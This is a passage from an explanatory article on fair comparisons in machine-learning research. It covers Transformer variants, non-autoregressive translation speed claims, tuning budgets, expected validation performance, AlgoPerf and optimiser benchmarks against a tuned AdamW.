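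RNMT+ did not clearly beat the Transformer. The standard deviations Chen and colleagues reported describe variation within one training run, not between seeds. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU, two equally good systems would differ by at least 0.27 about a third of the time, and by at least 0.55 about 5% of the time. RNMT+ also trained on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16, for the same 120 hours on English-French. Later in 2018, Ott and colleagues raised the Transformer's scores to 29.3 on English-German and 43.2 on English-French. Part of that increase came from checkpoint averaging and different scoring. Chen and colleagues found that the usual post-processing alone could add about 0.6 BLEU.

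Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on large language models in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*. Most large language models have only a decoder, which handles both the input and the output. The researchers gave the older encoder-decoder design newer components, such as a current method for representing word positions, and trained both designs at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After pretraining, the decoder-only models were much better at tasks described in a prompt. After further training on instructions, the encoder-decoder models performed about as well and ran more efficiently, so a comparison that stopped after pretraining would have underrated the older design.

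### Fifty-one variants of the Transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters and already included two later improvements: a different placement of layer normalisation and a form of relative positions. They kept the training settings fixed, except that a few variants used a different optimiser, and kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant where they could.

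They pretrained each variant on web text and fine-tuned it for language understanding, summarisation and question answering. Most of the study is about these tasks, but they also tested translation directly by training each variant from scratch on the WMT 2014 English-German data for 150,000 steps. The baseline scored 26.62 on the development set, about the same as the original big Transformer on newstest2013.

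| Variant | English-German BLEU | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RMS normalisation (a simpler layer normalisation) | 27.14 | +0.52 |
| GLU (a gated feed-forward layer) | 27.12 | +0.50 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.94 | +0.32 |
| Evolved Transformer | 26.58 | −0.04 |
| Weighted Transformer | 26.30 | −0.32 |
| Universal Transformer | 23.91 | −2.71 |
| Dynamic convolution | 17.03 | −9.59 |

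Of the 51 variants, 20 scored above the baseline on translation, none by more than 0.52 points. Even the largest lead could be due to chance. If all 51 were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected gap between the best score and the average would be about 0.45 points.

Gated feed-forward layers multiply one set of activations by another to control how much of it passes through. The evidence for them is stronger because four of the five versions gained between 0.25 and 0.50 BLEU. SwiGLU, one of the four, also lowered the early pretraining loss from 2.182 to 2.127, while the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.005. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation have since become standard, and Zhang and colleagues used both in all their models.

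Across all tasks, most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. The success of methods from the same codebase suggests that some gains depend on the surrounding implementation. To check for mistakes in their implementations of the other methods, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new implementation was correct.

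Fixed settings may still have put some variants at a disadvantage. The architecture alone can't explain the score of 17.03 for dynamic convolutions, because the method's inventors had matched self-attention with it on newstest2013. To see how much tuning could help, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on their first attempt. The best lowered the pretraining loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should not be so sensitive to its settings. That is a sensible requirement for choosing a method to adopt, but a method that fails it may still have worked as its inventors reported.

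The results on the other tasks are a poor guide to translation. Transparent attention, which connects the decoder to every encoder layer, cut the summarisation score from 17.78 to 10.40 but scored 0.18 BLEU above the baseline on translation. The translation results cover one language pair, apparently with one run per variant. They are good evidence that none of these changes brings a large, easy gain, but only weak evidence about differences of a few tenths of a BLEU point.

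A 2026 update, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues), tested 19 newer modifications, but only on English language models. It measured average accuracy on 12 tasks at 1.2 billion parameters. Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm gained 0.7 points but failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

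The headline result may be too pessimistic. Seven modifications that had looked promising at the smaller size finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues had only one baseline run at this size. But if baseline scores vary as little between runs as they did at the smaller size, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points, the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, and the strict test missed several real improvements. The significance tests also have a weakness, because they treat a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact.

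### Non-autoregressive translation

An ordinary decoder, which writes one token at a time, is called autoregressive. Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a model that predicts all the tokens at once so that a GPU can compute them in parallel. In symbols, it replaces

p(y|x) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) with p(y|x) = ∏ p(yᵢ | x)

where x is the source sentence and yᵢ is the token at position i. This makes it hard to choose one consistent translation. "Thank you" can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, but a model that chooses each word separately may produce "Danke Dank".

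Researchers reduced this problem with knowledge distillation, in which the new model learns from an ordinary model's translations instead of human ones. These vary less, so the new model has fewer alternatives to mix up. Some models also revise their output over several rounds. Papers then reported large speed-ups with a small loss in BLEU. *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021), for example, describes a model that ran 15.6 times as fast as an ordinary Transformer and scored about 2 BLEU lower. When an ordinary model selected from nine of the faster model's candidate translations, the gap fell to 0.8 BLEU and the speed-up to 9.0 times.

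The speed-up from non-autoregressive translation depends on how fast the autoregressive baseline is. In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) made the ordinary Transformer faster by moving layers from the decoder to the encoder. This helps because the encoder processes the source sentence once, while the decoder runs for every output token. For a translation of 25 tokens, six encoder and six decoder layers require 6 + 6 × 25 = 156 sequential layer computations, while twelve encoder layers and one decoder layer require 12 + 25 = 37. A non-autoregressive model with six layers on each side and four rounds of revision requires 6 + 6 × 4 = 30, only slightly fewer than 37.

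Kasai and colleagues tuned the dropout rate for every model, averaged the five best checkpoints and used distillation for both families. On English-French, they obtained these results (CMLM and DisCo are non-autoregressive models that revise their output):

| Model | BLEU | Speed, one sentence at a time | Speed, largest possible batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 41.98 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
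| Ordinary, 12 encoder layers and 1 decoder layer | 42.04 | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| CMLM, 4 rounds | 40.21 | 3.8× | 0.2× |
| CMLM, 10 rounds | 40.55 | 1.7× | 0.1× |
| DisCo | 40.60 | 3.6× | 0.2× |

The rearranged Transformer lost no quality and was nearly as fast as the fastest alternatives. When the GPU translated many sentences together, the non-autoregressive models were slower than even the original baseline. Large batches already keep the GPU busy, so total computation matters more than the number of successive steps. A model that revises its output processes the whole translation again in every round, while an ordinary decoder stores its earlier results. On English-German, the two kinds of model ran at about the same speed with batches of 50 sentences.

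Distillation had also made the quality gap look smaller. On English-German, DisCo with distillation and an ordinary Transformer without it both scored 27.4. Papers commonly made this comparison, which would have supported a claim of equal quality, but the ordinary Transformer scored 28.3 with distillation.

Schmidt and colleagues did the same for models that generate the translation in a single pass, which are faster than those in the table. One of their fastest models needed 11.9 milliseconds per sentence on a GPU, compared with 212.8 for a base Transformer with beam search, an almost 18-fold speed-up. A Transformer with a shallow decoder and other standard accelerations needed 82.7 milliseconds, which reduced the speed-up to about sevenfold. On a CPU, the speed-up fell from about 18-fold to 2.6-fold.

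Some of the non-autoregressive techniques still raised scores in this retest. The most useful was connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which gives the model more positions than it needs and lets it leave some blank, so that it doesn't have to predict the exact length first. CTC added 3.1 to 4.9 BLEU to the simplest model in four translation directions. Glancing training, which shows the decoder some of the reference words during training, added 2.0 to 2.9 points to the simplest model but only 0.2 to 0.6 to one with CTC, so most of its gain overlapped with CTC's. Copying the source words' vectors into the decoder, a common practice, gave no consistent benefit, and one version lowered the simplest model's English-German score from 20.8 to 14.2.

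Models with equal BLEU also differed in quality. On German-English, the best autoregressive and non-autoregressive models both scored 30.7, but human evaluators rated the autoregressive model's translations significantly higher. Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, found a similar discrepancy with COMET. On the WMT 2021 English-German test, their best non-autoregressive model scored 47.8 BLEU and an autoregressive base model 47.9, but their COMET scores were 0.15 and 0.39. They suggest that non-autoregressive models make unusual errors which BLEU penalises too lightly, or which COMET has not learned to judge. The German-English human ratings support the first explanation.

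Helcl had helped introduce CTC to translation. Helcl and colleagues later compared their own model with a leading entry in a WMT task on efficient translation, using each to translate a million sentences. Their model was faster on a GPU when translating one sentence at a time, taking 7,020 seconds to the entry's 16,851. The entry was faster in batches, taking 140 seconds to their model's 782, and on a 36-core CPU, taking 500 seconds to their model's 7,434. The entry also scored 7.5 BLEU higher.

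This comparison may instead be unfair to the non-autoregressive model, because the rival system came from a speed competition. Helcl and colleagues' own ordinary base model took 1,465 seconds in batches on the GPU, almost twice as long as their non-autoregressive model. A paper with only that baseline could have reported a speed-up even for batched translation, but it would not have shown that parallel decoding was the best way to make translation faster.

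Software differences also affect these figures. *End-to-End Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2018) reported a model only four times as fast as its baseline, a smaller speed-up than in earlier papers, and suggested that its toolkit might spend more time loading and processing data.

*Multilingual Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation without Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still measures speed one sentence at a time, which favours parallel models, on the grounds that users' requests arrive that way. That is reasonable for a live service with little traffic, but not for translating a large archive. The paper does treat parallel and autoregressive models alike in one respect, averaging the best five checkpoints for both.

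Researchers now have the same dispute about diffusion language models. In *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a diffusion model of 8 billion parameters with an ordinary language model of the same size on one GPU. The ordinary model produced more tokens per second in most settings. Techniques that reduced the number of rounds or the computation per round sometimes made the diffusion model faster for a single request, but it was again slower than the ordinary model as the batches grew.

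## Norms for comparing tuned and untuned systems

Narang and colleagues trained 51 Transformer variants with almost the same settings, while Kasai and colleagues tuned the dropout rate separately for each model. Both choices are reasonable, but they answer different questions and can produce different winners. Researchers use four standards of fairness:

| Standard | Question it answers | System it favours |
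|---|---|---|
| Untouched defaults for both | Which works better for someone who does no tuning? | The one whose defaults come from similar data |
| Identical settings for both | What happens if we swap one part of an existing recipe? | The one that the settings were tuned for |
| Best settings for each | Which is better at its best? | The one whose developers searched longer |
| Equal tuning budget for each | Which gives more for the same effort? | At small budgets, the one that is easier to tune |

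Comparing systems at their default settings takes little compute, but those defaults have usually been tuned already. Researchers choose a new method's defaults after experimenting with it, often on the datasets in their own paper. The baseline's defaults may come from very different data, and Araabi and Monz gained up to 7.3 BLEU by replacing such defaults.

Most readers probably want to know which system performs better at its best settings. But nobody can prove that they have found those settings, so the result also depends on how much tuning each system received. Giving both systems the same tuning budget removes that difference, but it supports only a narrower conclusion, such as that one system beat the other after 20 trials each. "The Evolved Transformer" (So et al.) did this on a small scale, selecting the learning-rate schedule for both the original Transformer and the evolved one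 from the same three options.

### How identical settings can decide the winner

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of the big Transformer on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs. The pre-norm version applies layer normalisation before each sub-layer. The post-norm version applies it after adding the sub-layer's output to its input, as the original Transformer does. They tried the same 200 combinations of learning rate, dropout and other settings on both versions, then gave each version the settings that had worked best for the other. The scores are BLEU on the development set:

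| Settings | Pre-norm | Post-norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for pre-norm | 30.85 | 11.19 | Pre-norm leads by 19.66 |
| Best for post-norm | 29.75 | 30.20 | Post-norm leads by 0.45 |
| Each with its own best | 30.85 | 30.20 | Pre-norm leads by 0.65 |

The two systems use identical settings in each of the first two rows, but the winner changes from one row to the other. A group that tuned the pre-norm model and copied its settings to the post-norm model would conclude that post-norm hardly works.

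Post-norm's lead of 0.45 is less certain than the collapse to 11.19. Post-norm's 30.20 is the highest of 200 scores, so luck probably raised it a little, while the pre-norm model's 29.75 had no such advantage. But the pre-norm model scored above 29.75 with more than 20 of the other combinations, which suggests that post-norm's settings did not suit the pre-norm model.

Two systems can need very different values for a setting with the same name. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimiser, needed about 0.6.

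Comparing systems under identical settings can still support a claim of improvement if the settings favour the baseline. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes experiments that replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, but kept the learning rates that earlier researchers had tuned for AdamW. If Muon wins, poor tuning of AdamW's learning rate is unlikely to be the reason, and tuning Muon would probably widen its lead. If Muon loses, the experiment doesn't show which optimiser is better.

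### Expected validation performance

Giving both systems an equal tuning budget does not settle how large that budget should be. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a curve instead of a single score. For each number of trials n, the curve gives the expected validation performance, which is the development score a researcher could expect from the best of n randomly chosen settings. Drawing the curve needs no extra training because it uses scores from a random search already run.

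The estimate is

E(n) = Σᵥ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the distinct scores v in the search, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower. The bracket is the probability that the best of n trials equals v, which happens when all n scored at most v but not all scored below it. The earlier calculation for the best of n seeds assumed normally distributed scores. This formula uses the observed scores, so it also includes real differences between good and bad settings.

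Suppose a group tries four random settings for each of two systems. System A scores 26.0, 26.2, 26.4 and 26.6 BLEU on the development set, and system B scores 20.0, 25.0, 26.5 and 27.5. With two trials, the four probabilities are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. For system B this gives

20.0 × 1/16 + 25.0 × 3/16 + 26.5 × 5/16 + 27.5 × 7/16 = 26.25

| Trials | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.30 | 24.75 |
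| 2 | 26.43 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 26.49 | 26.81 |
| 4 | 26.52 | 27.07 |

System A is better with one or two trials, and system B is better with three or more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 26.6 and 27.5, would not show this.

The table also shows a flaw in the formula. The best of system B's four trials scored 27.5, but the estimate for four trials is 27.07, because the formula treats the trials as draws with replacement and may count the same one twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimator is biased and tends to err downwards, and derives an unbiased one. For two trials, averaging the best score over every pair of different trials removes the bias and gives 26.47 for system A and 26.75 for system B, so B is already ahead. With 50 or 100 trials and a small n, the correction is much smaller.

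Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real data. On a sentiment classification task, they ran 50 trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear method, and a convolutional network. Logistic regression was better on average with budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the network was better with larger ones. They also estimated that random search would need 55 trials and 18 days on one GPU to match the published score of a well-known question-answering model. The original paper had reported no such search, so readers could not tell how much effort the score required.

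A group that can't give both systems equal tuning budgets should give the larger one to the baseline. If the new system still wins, giving it more trials would not change the conclusion. If the new system received more tuning, its lead could come from the method, the tuning or both.

### Population-based training

A translation experiment at DeepMind shows how much the choice of baseline matters when evaluating a tuning method. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 32 copies of a base Transformer in parallel, each on one GPU for 400,000 steps, with different initial learning rates and dropout rates. Every 2,000 steps, they compared each copy's recent BLEU scores on newstest2012 with those of another copy. If the other copy's scores were significantly better, they replaced the first copy's parameters and settings with the other's,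 raised or lowered each setting by 20%, and continued training.

| English-German system | newstest2012 (development) | newstest2014 (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | not reported | 21.23 |
| Random search | 23.71 | 22.30 |
| Population-based training | 24.23 | 22.65 |

(The scores are low because each training step used a sixteenth of the usual number of tokens.)

Random search is the fair baseline for population-based training, because both used 32 copies and searched over the same settings. Population-based training scored 0.35 points higher on the test set. A comparison with the original settings would have shown a gain of 1.42 points, three quarters of it from ordinary tuning. Some of that tuning may simply have turned on the two extra dropout options that also helped the baseline in the UniDrop experiments.

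Even the 0.35-point gain is uncertain, because Jaderberg and colleagues do not report repeating the translation experiment. If each final score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.35 points about 22% of the time. The larger gain of 0.52 points on newstest2012 is no better evidence, because population-based training used that text to choose among its copies throughout the run.

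### AlgoPerf and its tuning rules

Authors who introduce a method also control the baselines they compare it with. Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, to remove that control. Entrants may change the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the regularisation, but not the model. The organisers run every entry on the same hardware and measure how long it takes to reach a target score on each of several tasks. One task is to train a big Transformer on WMT German-English data until it reaches about 30.85 BLEU, scored with SacreBLEU.

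AlgoPerf has two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, entrants supply one search space for all the tasks, and the organisers sample settings from it and count only the fastest successful run. The 2023 design allowed 20 trials, but the first competition used five. The organisers repeat the search five times and take the median, so one lucky search can't decide the result. Under self-tuning, an entry gets no external tuning trials, and any time it spends adjusting its own settings counts as training time.

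The entrant's search space counts as part of the method because it affects the score that a given number of trials can reach. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW with a narrow search space and with a broad one that contained it. After 20 trials, the typical best score on the WMT task was 31.35 BLEU with the narrow space and 31.00 with the broad one, because the broad search wasted more trials on poor settings. A baseline given the same number of trials can therefore score 0.35 points lower if its search space is too wide.

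Systems being compared also have to be tuned for the same goal. In one experiment, AdamW was tuned on an image task for two training lengths, one 25% longer than the other. Both runs ended with nearly the same error, but the longer one looked slower because its learning rate took longer to fall. The claim that the Weighted Transformer trains faster than the original Transformer has the same weakness.

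Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries. One entrant, Schedule-Free AdamW, replaces the falling learning rate with a running average of the parameters. The baseline was NadamW, a variant of AdamW. On the WMT task, they used these fractions of the time allowed under external tuning:

| Algorithm | External tuning | Self-tuning |
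|---|---|---|
| NadamW (baseline) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.33 | 0.94 |

With five tuning trials, Schedule-Free AdamW trained the translation model in 0.33 of the baseline's time. Without them, it was slower than the baseline on this task, though it won the self-tuning competition across all tasks. The two sets of rules used separate versions of each algorithm, so tuning may not explain the whole change. The 0.33 also excludes the compute used by the other four trials. A group with five idle machines can run the trials in parallel and get its model sooner, but a group that pays for every GPU-hour may not save money.

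*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports newer self-tuning results for 13 entries on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and no task ran for more than about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Anyone who saw only the ranking would have credited AdEMAMix with the baseline's result. A version that really used the slow average came twelfth.

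They also tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers and scored them by speed, sometimes extrapolating from runs that had not reached the target. With separate settings for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NadamW 1.51. With one setting for all nine tasks, NadamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. At budgets of up to five trials, a third method, DiLoCo, beat both, so which of the three is best depends on which comparison is considered fair.

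### New optimisers against a tuned AdamW

Many recent papers claim that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, reports a nearly twofold speed-up from giving different parts of the network different learning rates.

Wen and colleagues suspected that the baselines were weak. Several of these papers trained AdamW with the recipe published for GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The blockwise method was also compared with AdamW trained this way, but Wen and colleagues did not retest it.

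One study tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopping when no change did. It then calculated how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each rival. The largest speed-up over AdamW was 1.4 times, on small models. At 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1 times, and the lower loss no longer led to better results on other tests.

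The original papers on the optimizers Soap and Sophia show why it matters how a baseline is tuned. The Soap paper tuned AdamW separately and claimed a 1.4-fold speed-up, close to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW unusually low. Sophia's claimed twofold speed-up largely disappeared in the retest.

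Careful studies can still disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares 11 tuned methods and finds some consistently worse than AdamW and others better only for certain lengths of training. It ranks AdEMAMix and another optimiser, Mars, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars. They attribute the difference mainly to batch size, and partly to how thoroughly each study tuned learning rates.

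Muon's advantage over AdamW also depends on whether the two optimisers are given equal training data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared them on two small language models and two image tasks, with 23 candidate settings for each optimiser. After training on the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. But its updates took longer to compute, and with equal training time AdamW was ahead on both language models. A faster implementation of Muon could reverse that. Muon's results also worsened more when fewer settings were tried. With one randomly chosen candidate, its average loss during training was 13.7% worse than with its best candidate, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten candidates, the figures were 0.7% and 0.1%.

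Some gains survive equal tuning. *Muon-C* (2026) adapts Muon to convolutional networks and tests every optimiser at ten learning rates on image generation. On the larger dataset, Muon-C had an error score of 12.02, compared with 13.24 for ordinary Muon and 13.53 for AdamW. In other cases, little difference remains between the tuned methods. In one comparison in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), the final losses of all the methods, each at its best learning rate, spanned 0.032, while AdamW's results varied by 0.026 from seed to seed.

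### What a paper should report

The evidence supports a short set of reporting rules for translation papers:

- Print the baseline's published score next to the re-run score. Marie and colleagues advise against basing any claim of improvement on copied scores alone.
- For each system, give the search space, the search method, the number of trials and the chosen settings. The count should include trials made while developing the new method.
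- Use one rule for choosing or averaging checkpoints, and compare the systems at the end of training. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls.
- Retrain the chosen settings with several new seeds, and report the mean and the spread. When Dahl and colleagues retrained the winners of their 200-trial searches, the scores often fell back.
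- Score both systems' raw output with the same SacreBLEU signature.

If there is enough compute, the clearest table reports both systems' scores with default settings and again after the same number of tuning trials. Readers can then see whether the new method needs tuning to beat the baseline, and whether its lead shrinks when the baseline is tuned too.

Papers used to leave out most details of their tuning. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched. Dodge and colleagues proposed a checklist that covers these items as well as computing hardware, running time, code and development scores. The checklist built on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, made compulsory in 2019.

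In 2022, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, adopted a checklist with similar questions. They cover total computation, the search for settings, and whether each result is a single run, a mean or a maximum. These questions make hidden tuning easier to spot. But authors can answer them all truthfully after tuning only the new system, because none covers whether the baseline received the same tuning budget.

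### Cost, rich laboratories and methods that need no tuning

Tuning both systems fairly takes a lot of compute. A base Transformer took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs in 2017, so 20 trials for each of two systems would have taken 20 days on the same machine. In the AlgoPerf competition, scoring one externally tuned entry took about 3,469 hours on an eight-GPU machine, and the whole competition took about 49,240 hours.

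A fair comparison requires equal tuning budgets, but they can be small. Five trials for each system are better evidence than 50 for the new one and none for the baseline. With the base Transformer, those ten trials would have taken five days. Researchers can also save computation by tuning small models and extrapolating to larger ones. Wen and colleagues predicted AdamW's settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters this way, and the resulting loss was within 0.003 of what a full search achieved. This worked because they had already tuned 12 smaller set-ups, so it would not help a group with only one model to train.

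Any standard that rewards the best score favors rich laboratories, since they can search for longer. Dodge and colleagues cite a language model that its developers tuned for 1,500 rounds. A small group that loses to it after 20 trials can't tell whether its idea is worse or just less tuned. Expected validation performance reduces this problem, because a laboratory with 1,500 random trials can also report what it would expect from 20. Some advantage remains because an experienced group knows which ranges are worth searching, and the trial count doesn't include the earlier work through which it learned this. Popular baselines benefit from such experience too, so equal trial counts can be unfair to a new method.

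One objection to equal tuning is that it ignores the value of methods that need no tuning. Someone training a very large model may be able to do only one run, and a method that works well the first time is more useful to them than one that does better only after 50 trials. This is a good reason to report results for one trial as well as for many, but it does not justify comparing a new method with a badly tuned baseline and attributing the whole gain to the method's design.

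A method that is claimed to need no tuning must also be tested on unfamiliar tasks, because its inventors may have tuned it on the familiar ones. In the first AlgoPerf competition, the organisers drew a modified version of most tasks only after entrants had submitted their code. An entry that failed on the modified task lost its credit for the original. The optimiser CASPR Adaptive reached the target on the standard WMT task faster than the baseline but stopped with an error on the modified version, so its translation result did not count.
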